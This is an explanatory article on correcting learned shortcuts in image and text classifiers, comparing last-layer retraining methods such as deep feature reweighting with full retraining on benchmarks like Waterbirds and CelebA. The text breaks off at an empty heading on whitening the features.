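# Post-hoc feature selection versus retraining for correcting learned shortcuts

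## What is a learned shortcut, and where can it be corrected?

A learned shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an irrelevant cue. It works on the model's training data, where the cue tends to accompany the right answer, and fails when the two no longer occur together. A model trained to find cows in photographs may respond to the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. In one, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had largely learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, this worked well enough until the scans came from new hospitals.

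Researchers can correct such models by changing a small part of the trained network, or by training the whole network with an objective or a mixture of data meant to discourage the shortcut. Changing a small part usually takes far less computation, but it can work only if the network has already learned the features it needs. If a network detects cows but puts too much weight on grass, for example, a small change may be enough.

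The field has no settled vocabulary for learned shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of those names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but relied on signals unrelated to the sums. The most convenient terms for comparing corrections come from work on group robustness, and a dataset of birds illustrates them.

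### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and in the training set 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The bird's appearance is the core feature, the property of the input that the intended rule uses. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine it.

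A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four, with these numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes but swaps the bird types, making waterbirds on water the largest group. This looks like a mistake. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. Since 95% of waterbirds have a water background, the group of 1,057 must be waterbirds on water, and the two larger groups must be landbirds. A table in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels for them, also assigns the sizes this way.

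The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies all 240 of these images but still classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%.

Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the network's parameters so as to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Waterbirds on land supply about 1.2% of the terms in that average. They matter just as little to average accuracy: a model could misclassify every one of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points. Hence the use of worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images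 and 60.0% in its worst group. (The test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. To get the average, the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data.)

Three other benchmarks are common in this literature. In CelebA, the model must classify whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut and do poorly on the 1,521 training examples (out of 206,175) that combine a negation with entailment. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changed test conditions, adapted the third dataset, CivilComments,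 for this purpose. It contains 450,000 comments to classify as toxic or not, and mentions of a demographic identity are the spurious feature. The score is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with two labels.

Standard training leaves a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. On MultiNLI, they found 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.1% and 55.6% for CivilComments.

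### Where a correction can act

A trained classifier has the form f(x) = h(e(x)). The feature extractor e consists of every layer before the last and turns an input x into a vector of features. The last layer h is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the output. In a network trained on Waterbirds, some entries of e(x) might respond to the shape of a beak and others to waves or tree trunks, and the weights in h determine how much each one affects the output.

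The corrections differ in which part of this they change.

- Last-layer retraining freezes e and fits a new h. Its best-known form, deep feature reweighting (DFR), does so on held-out data in which every group is equally common.
- Neuron selection works on single entries of e(x), or on single units further back in the network, and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero or by some number below one.
- Feature editing works on directions. A network may spread its information about the background over many units, so that no single one is worth switching off. If the unit vector v is the direction in which the activations z move when the background changes, an edit can replace z with z − v(v·z), which removes the component along v and leaves the rest alone. One method that Delzer and Bender tested does this and then sets the component to its average over examples without the cue. The edit need not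 come just before h, since a network can be cut open between any two layers.
- Full retraining changes e and h together. It may start from scratch or continue from an existing model, and it discourages the shortcut through the objective, as invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) do, or through the mixture of training data.

All of these except full retraining are post-hoc corrections. Last-layer retraining counts as post hoc, even though it fits new weights and needs labelled data, because it leaves the feature extractor e unchanged. This matters for the comparison because a post-hoc correction can only reweigh, remove or alter what e already computes, whereas full retraining can make e compute something else. Usage of the term varies. Delzer and Bender, for instance, ran Group DRO on a model that had already learned the shortcut and described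 this as post hoc. Here it counts as full retraining if the whole network keeps learning, because e can then change.

### A numerical example

A problem with two features can be solved by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c and the spurious feature s are also +1 or −1. c equals y 90% of the time, s equals y 95% of the time, and the two are independent given y. The feature extractor outputs both exactly, e(x) = (c, s), so the last layer only has to weight them. For example, c could represent a somewhat blurred view of the bird and s the background.

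Suppose standard training uses the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), and has plenty of data. The score that minimizes the average loss is then the log-odds of y = +1 given the two features. Because the features are independent given y, Bayes' rule lets their contributions simply add up:

score = ln(0.90/0.10) × c + ln(0.95/0.05) × s = 2.197c + 2.944s

The model predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. If c and s agree, the score has their shared sign and a magnitude of 5.141. If they disagree, it has the sign of s and a magnitude of 0.747. The prediction therefore always matches s. Accuracy is 95% overall, 100% in the two groups where s matches y, and 0% in the two groups where s contradicts y.

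The core feature has a substantial weight in this model, but it changes the model's confidence without ever changing its answer. The model assigns its answer a probability of 99.4% when the features agree and 67.9% when they conflict.

A rule that followed c alone would be right 90% of the time in every group, so its worst-group accuracy would also be 90%. On the training data, however, its accuracy is five points lower than that of the model above, and its average loss is 0.325 even with the best possible weight on c, compared with 0.119. Standard training is therefore working as intended when it produces a model that relies on s, because s is better evidence about y under the training conditions. If those conditions changed so that s equaled y only half the time, the trained model's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the rule based on c would stay at 90%.

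The example is harsher than Waterbirds in one respect. In Waterbirds, the bird fully determines the label, so a model that identified birds perfectly would beat the background rule even on the training set. Networks still rely on the background, more because it is easy to fit than because it predicts the label best. Delzer and Bender describe this as a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on simple cues such as background texture when several cues predict the label.

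### Why training accuracy cannot tell the rules apart

In the clearest cases, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on every training example. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape (the intended rule), counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or checking position. All three work equally well on new pictures made the same way, so a held-out test set from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

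*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but behave differently on test data. Training may arrive at either one, depending on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some rules over others) and on chance factors such as the random starting values.

Distinguishing the intended rule from the shortcut requires disambiguating data, which are labelled examples on which the core and spurious features disagree. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives an example using professional biographies. Its ambiguous training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and testing on that set could not reveal which of the two a classifier had learned. Its balanced set contained equal numbers of men and women in both professions.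 When a classifier trained on the ambiguous set to recognise professions was tested on the balanced set, its predictions matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and the person's gender in 87.4%.

Including some training examples that conflict with a shortcut does not always stop a model from learning it. The Waterbirds training set has 240 such examples, and the standard model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% in its worst group on new images. A large network can fit a few exceptions one by one and keep the shortcut for everything else, as Delzer and Bender also explain. So even worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of shortcut use when it is calculated on the training images.

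The numerical example fails for another reason. c and s disagree in 14% of the training examples, which is plenty, but s is right in about two thirds of those cases, so the conflicts as a whole favor the shortcut. In a sample where all four groups were equally common, s would match y only half the time, and c would be right in nine conflicts out of ten. The proportion of conflicts in which c is right therefore matters as well as the number of conflicts, which is why *Sparse Feature Circuits* defines disambiguating data as data in which the unintended signal predicts the label less well than the intended one. To get such data, somebody usually has to know what the spurious feature is and label examples for it, and this may be the hardest part in practice. Delzer and Bender found that the need for group labels hinders many corrections, and that when the validation data are as skewed as the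 training data, there are too few minority examples to choose a method's settings reliably.

Agents that choose actions face the same kind of ambiguity as classifiers. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels with a coin always at the far end, and it ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. They compare this to classifiers that use unreliable features, since both behave competently in training and fail outside it. They add that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in a classifier, whereas in reinforcement learning, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what it rewards.

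## Does a network that relies on a shortcut still learn the right features?

Post-hoc correction works only if the feature extractor already computes the core feature. Low worst-group accuracy does not show whether it does, because a Waterbirds model that misclassifies waterbirds on land may lack good features for telling birds apart, or may have them but give the background more weight in the last layer. To distinguish these cases, researchers can remove the spurious feature from the test images and see whether accuracy recovers. They can also freeze the feature extractor and measure how accurately a new linear classifier predicts the core feature from its output, which is called decoding.

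### Waterbirds without the background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each model on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
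| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The model in the last row trained on no minority examples, yet with the backgrounds removed it did about as well as the model trained on balanced data. A model trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the shortcut had only slightly reduced the other models' ability to recognise birds.

A model's score for a full image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer added the two features, much as it adds c and s in the numerical example above, and with the background removed, the prediction depended on the bird. The result also held when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. A model trained without minority examples scored 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% once the birds were removed. Networks therefore do not always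 favor backgrounds over objects.

However, the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned its bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds.

### Simplicity bias

Experiments on networks without pretraining had seemed much less encouraging. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied the simplicity bias mentioned above, measuring simplicity by the number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, the boundary needs six pieces.

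Researchers trained small networks on data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many seven-band features that each allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% on test data. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, and they made no use of the others. When the training data lacked the simple feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features and reached 100%. Standard training favored the feature that was worse evidence about the label, whereas in the numerical example it favored s because s was better evidence.

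The same thing happened with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Both halves predicted the label, but several standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Averaging several networks did not help on these datasets, nor did adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes. It is less clear how far this carries over to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition.

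### Decoding the Dominoes images

Shah and colleagues measured what the networks' outputs depended on, so their results don't show whether the networks still represented the ignored feature internally. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on similar two-part images called Dominoes. The top half always showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half, the core feature, showed a 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or truck (MNIST-CIFAR). They trained a ResNet-20 from random starting weights, so pretraining could not help.

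When the top half predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. To test what the network had learned, the researchers decoded the core feature using data in which all groups were equally common. Blanking out the top half would have been an unfair test, because a blank looks more like a 1 than a 0. When the correlation between the top half and the label was 95% or 99%, decoding was almost as accurate on all three datasets as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. With a perfect correlation, decoding still worked well for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks.

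A control experiment weakens the result for perfect correlation. The researchers trained a network on the top halves only and then tried to decode the bottom halves from it. This gave 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Decoding from the network trained on whole images worked about as well for clothing and vehicles, and was clearly better only for digits, at 99%. In the clothing case, the decoder may therefore just have used general shape features that the network had learned from zeros and ones. Such features are still useful for a correction, but they do not show that the network learned the core feature alongside the shortcut.

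Another test suggests that the loss is gradual. A small network was trained to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own usual color. When the correlation between color and class was 95%, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At 99.5% it rose from 0% to 80.4%, and at 100% from 0% to 77.3%.

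### Cases in which the core feature is lost

Decoding can also fail when the correlation is imperfect. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on 32-bit strings. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or (XOR) and so depends on whether bits differ, not on any single bit. The networks already favored the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, even though the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

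The hard feature could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. Individual input bits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, but the network had not combined them into the feature. Last-layer retraining would therefore have had almost no representation of the feature to use.

In another experiment, they used images in which two of three features (shape, texture and color) predicted the label perfectly. The networks favored color over shape and shape over texture. When AlexNet, an older image network, was trained on images where color and shape both predicted the label, shape became less decodable from some layers than it had been before training. (Untrained networks already pass on some information about their inputs.) *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and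 more* (2024) reports that in networks trained to predict every feature at once, adding simple features to the data tended to reduce how much of the variation in the network's activations the complex ones explained. This is weaker evidence against the premise, since a feature can explain little of the variation and still be decodable.

Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that networks learn the core feature well in many practical problems. The bit-string networks had only 256 training examples, which may explain much of the difference. Research on how networks learn during training helps explain why the amount of data matters.

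### How a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied features whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one case, each feature was a parity, the product of several bits that are each +1 or −1. A parity of more bits is harder to learn because the gradient that drives its learning at the start of training shrinks by a factor of roughly the input's length for every two bits added. The core feature always equaled the label, and the spurious feature equaled the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

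Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and the core feature not at all. It then assigns probability λ to the label that the spurious feature suggests. Under the logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. This is 1 − λ for the majority examples, which make up a share λ of the data, and λ for the minority examples, which make up the rest. The average is

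λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a spurious correlation, the network would initially give each answer a probability of 1/2, so the average would be 1/2. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at a correlation of 95% and 0.04 at 99%. At 100% it is zero, because a network that has fully learned the shortcut makes no errors and so can't learn anything else.

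In the experiments, a slower start did not stop the network from eventually learning the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation of 99%, but the network received fresh examples at every step. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse performance. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a small network might never learn the core feature, because neurons that encode the spurious feature continue to do so, leaving less capacity for the core one.

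In the larger networks, separate groups of neurons learned the core and spurious features. At high correlations, the network retained the spurious feature even after it had learned the core one. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that had learned the spurious feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, note that the premise behind DFR had lacked a theoretical justification. They study a two-layer network trained on data whose core feature is the XOR of two bits and whose spurious feature is a single bit. They prove that if the minority share of the data shrinks quickly enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the XOR alone. If the minority share stays constant,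 they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature while keeping the spurious one.

A network can learn the shortcut before the core feature or at the same time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network initially learns the spurious feature faster if that feature is common and strong enough. Qiu and colleagues also tested features that a network can build up in steps, and the network learned the core and spurious ones at the same time.

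### Does robust training produce better features?

If standard training often learns the core feature, methods that retrain the whole network may owe their success to something other than better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by comparing standard training with several group-robustness methods. One was Group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimize the loss of the worst group. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy before and after refitting its last layer with DFR. The results for Waterbirds were:

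| Training method | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Worst-group accuracy depends on both the features and how the last layer weights them. Fitting the new last layers in the same way removes differences in weighting, so any remaining difference should come from the features. Group DRO had been almost 22 points ahead, but standard training scored slightly higher once both had new last layers, so Group DRO's lead probably did not come from better features. Group DRO also gained nothing from its new last layer, which suggests that its original weighting was already close to the best for its features.

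The pattern held on the other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After the refit, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points. The researchers tuned Group DRO's settings for worst-group accuracy but did not tune those of standard training, so the comparison was not tilted towards standard training.

Two further findings also suggest that networks relying on a shortcut still learn the core feature. Many Group DRO runs deteriorated late in training, but refitting the last layer largely reversed the decline, so the networks had changed how they weighted their features without losing the core one. On CelebA, training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted and the highest afterward.

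Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, though. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, so ImageNet features alone could account for most of the 91.1% in the table. The satellite images and X-rays are better evidence because they look little like ImageNet photographs and training improved the features more.

The choice of model mattered more than the training method. Across 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on the satellite images, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. The X-rays were an exception, apparently because the original last layers already weighted the features well. A large pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with standard training and a new last layer. Vision transformers, which process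 an image as a sequence of patches, showed no qualitative advantage over convolutional networks. Pretraining mattered a great deal on Waterbirds and the satellite images and less on CelebA. The kind of pretraining mattered less than whether the model was pretrained at all.

### When the premise holds

Whether a network learns the core feature thus depends on how often the training examples break the correlation, how much harder the core feature is to learn than the spurious one, and how much training data there is. Pretraining can make up for a shortage of data or of examples that break the correlation. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, compared with 92.9% for a pretrained network. On CelebA, which has over thirty times as many training images, worst-group accuracy after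 last-layer retraining was 85.0% without pretraining and 88.3% with it. A pretrained network that saw no minority examples of Waterbirds until its last layer was refitted still reached 89.9%.

A network that relies on a shortcut can also learn the right features only partly. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained networks on skewed data, which contained a strong shortcut, and on clean data, which did not, and compared their errors on test images without the shortcut. They then trained the last layer on the clean data and the earlier layers on the skewed data. In pretrained networks, this removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error caused by the shortcut. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the shortcut had raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a clean last layer would have lowered it to a little over 7%. Most of the remaining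 extra error came from the layers just before the last one, which last-layer retraining does not change.

That study is recent, but its architectures date from 2022 or earlier, and most other tests on realistic data also used pretrained image and text models from before 2025. Evidence on newer models is mostly about behavior. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that even the best often relied on spurious cues. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with kinds of cue that were absent from those examples. Either result could occur whether or not the models already had the core features, so decoding is still needed to test the premise on such models.

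## How does retraining only the last layer work?

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the standard version of last-layer retraining, deep feature reweighting (DFR), to correct networks that have learned the core feature but give too much weight to the spurious one.

### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

DFR needs a small held-out set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues took theirs from the validation data, which researchers normally use only to choose settings. The steps are:

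1. Train the whole network on the training set in the standard way, without group labels or special weights.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the held-out examples through the frozen feature extractor and store the features (2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50). Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset. Keep every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set contains 467, 466, 133 and 133 images in its four groups, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532.
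4. Fit a logistic regression to the subset, choosing the weights w that minimize the average loss plus λ × Σ|wⱼ|. This added term is an L1 penalty, which can push the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights. Because the last layer is linear, this is the same as averaging the ten scores.

The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on half of the validation data, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all the validation data. The table gives accuracy before and after DFR, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

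| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Fitting 2,048 weights to about 500 images risks serious overfitting. The L1 penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports similar results with an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights, so the kind of penalty may matter less than having one. On CelebA, averaging three fits gave 88.6%, compared with 85% for a single fit.

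Using new examples for the refit matters more. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. They argue that the feature extractor has already fitted the blond men in that subset, so their features no longer resemble those of blond men outside the training set. To check this, they left the blond men out of the first stage and used them only for the refit, and worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

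Retraining more of the network on the balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, retraining the last block of layers gave 83.0%, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 77.8%. This is weak evidence about full retraining in general, because the network had only the small balanced set to learn from.

### The numerical example after DFR

In the numerical example, standard training gave the score 2.197c + 2.944s, which always followed s. Suppose DFR refits the two weights on held-out data with equal numbers in all four groups. Now s equals y in only half of the examples, while c still equals y in 90% of them. The best weights are again log-odds:

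score = ln(0.90/0.10) × c + ln(0.50/0.50) × s = 2.197c

The weight on s falls to zero and the weight on c stays the same. The model now uses only c, which gives 90% accuracy in every group but lowers accuracy under the training conditions from 95% to 90%. The benchmarks show the same tradeoff, with average accuracy falling by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

The held-out data in the example doesn't need to be exactly balanced. If s equals y in a share p of that data, the weight on s is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is smaller than the weight on c whenever p is below 90%, so the classifier follows c whenever c and s disagree. Raising the share of examples in which s contradicts y from 5% to just over 10% would therefore be enough.

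Real networks change less abruptly, but partial balance gives them much of the benefit too. LaBonte and colleagues started from balanced sets and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others from the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave, on average across the four benchmarks, 67% of the improvement over standard training that the fully balanced sets gave.

### Retraining with fewer group labels

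Class-balanced retraining needs no group labels. It samples the held-out data so that each class, rather than each group, is equally common. In the CelebA training set, 2% of the men are blond. Making blond and non-blond people equally common raises this to about 11%, so the last layer needs less evidence from the hair itself before it classifies a man as blond. Being male still counts as strongly against blond hair as before, because balancing the classes does not change the share of men within each class. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of sampling the held-out data (their version of CivilComments merges the identities into one feature, so it has four groups instead of 16). The worst-group accuracies were:

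| | As it comes | Class-balanced | Group-balanced (DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On average, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing, but the effect varies by dataset. MultiNLI's three classes are already equally common, so balancing them changes nothing. The classes in the numerical example are also equally common, so class-balanced retraining would leave the model relying on s.

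Waterbirds makes class balancing look more effective than it is, because its validation set already splits each bird type evenly between land and water. Balancing the two classes therefore balances all four groups as well. The 92.6% is in effect a DFR result, with the group balance supplied by the makers of the dataset. CelebA and CivilComments are the informative cases. Class balancing nearly matched DFR on CivilComments but fell 13 points short on CelebA.

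Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) finds minority examples through the network's own mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and keep the other 20% for refitting the last layer. (This is a different Qiu from the first author of *Complexity Matters*.) Each held-out example i gets a weight

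μᵢ ∝ exp(−γpᵢ) / nᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, and nᵢ is the number of held-out examples with that label. The setting γ controls how strongly the method favors examples that the network gets wrong. At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example with pᵢ near zero counts about 80 times as much as one from the same class with pᵢ near one. The new last layer is trained to minimize the weighted loss plus a penalty on its squared distance from the old one. The examples must be held out because a large network fits almost all of its training data, so nearly every pᵢ would be close to one.

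On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, compared with 25% each for perfect balance. The same γ works well in the numerical example. The original model gives the correct label a probability of 99.4% when both features are right, 67.9% when only s is right, 32.1% when only c is right and 0.6% when both are wrong. The formula raises the share of weight on examples in which s contradicts y from 5% to 50.4%. Without the penalty on distance, the refitted score is 0.81c − 0.02s, so the model relies on c and reaches 90% in every group. The coefficient on c is much lower than DFR's 2.197 because AFR also emphasizes examples in which c is wrong. AFR can't distinguish examples that contradict the shortcut from those that are hard for other reasons.

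On CelebA, AFR reached 82.0% accuracy in the worst group, while the same refit with true group-balanced weights reached 86%. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst one and gets much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the original predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance the groups either. The predictions therefore lack the information needed to balance the groups, and a better formula would not recover it.

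AFR added about 6% to the time of standard training. It still uses some group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, but very few may be enough. On Waterbirds, five group-labelled examples gave almost the full improvement, whereas DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than standard training.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of class labels needed. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), compares the trained network with a copy saved early in training and needs labels only for the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. With less than 3% of the held-out class labels, it reached 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, well above class-balanced retraining with all the held-out labels. The choice of examples may explain only part of this gain, since randomly chosen examples gave 80.2% on CelebA, though with much more variation between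 runs.

### Why does retraining help on imbalanced data?

LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained a network on 95% of it with the classes balanced, and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, again with the classes balanced. On three of the four benchmarks, this beat class-balanced training on the whole set, by up to 17 points in the worst group. The result was hard to explain because the two parts were equally skewed. In the numerical example, refitting could not produce such a gain, since a new sample with the same proportions has the same log-odds and so gives the same weights.

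Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the features differ between training and held-out examples. Late in training, a network may map all training examples of a class to nearly the same feature vector, an effect known as neural collapse. Majority groups would dominate that vector, and the last layer would fit them. Held-out examples don't collapse in this way, so refitting the last layer on them by gradient descent might lead to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Earlier theory had shown that this classifier has the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

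They tested each part of the explanation. To measure collapse they used

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_B⁺ is its pseudo-inverse and K is the number of classes. The measure approaches zero as the examples of each class converge. On all four benchmarks it fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were of similar size, so the two sets of features did not differ in the way that the explanation requires.

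The evidence did not support the maximum-margin part either. The refitted last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A larger margin also did not reliably go with better accuracy. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53, depending on the dataset and group.

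Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the first stage and the refit, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. Refitting the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and weaker on the other two datasets.

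Results on the benchmarks with their usual proportions were consistent with this. Without class balancing, retraining on an equally skewed held-out set either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the accuracy from standard training on all the data.

Something else must therefore explain the earlier gains. Hill and colleagues attribute those on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in the first stage by sampling the rarer class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy fall sharply during training on these datasets. Refitting only the last layer avoids that instability and recovers the loss. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues credit the more balanced validation set. This explains the 92.6% in the table above, but not the gain LaBonte and colleagues reported on Waterbirds when they split only the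 training set. A few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments also beat every version of standard training by more than one standard deviation. Group balance thus explains most of the benefit, but perhaps not all of it.

### Whitening the features

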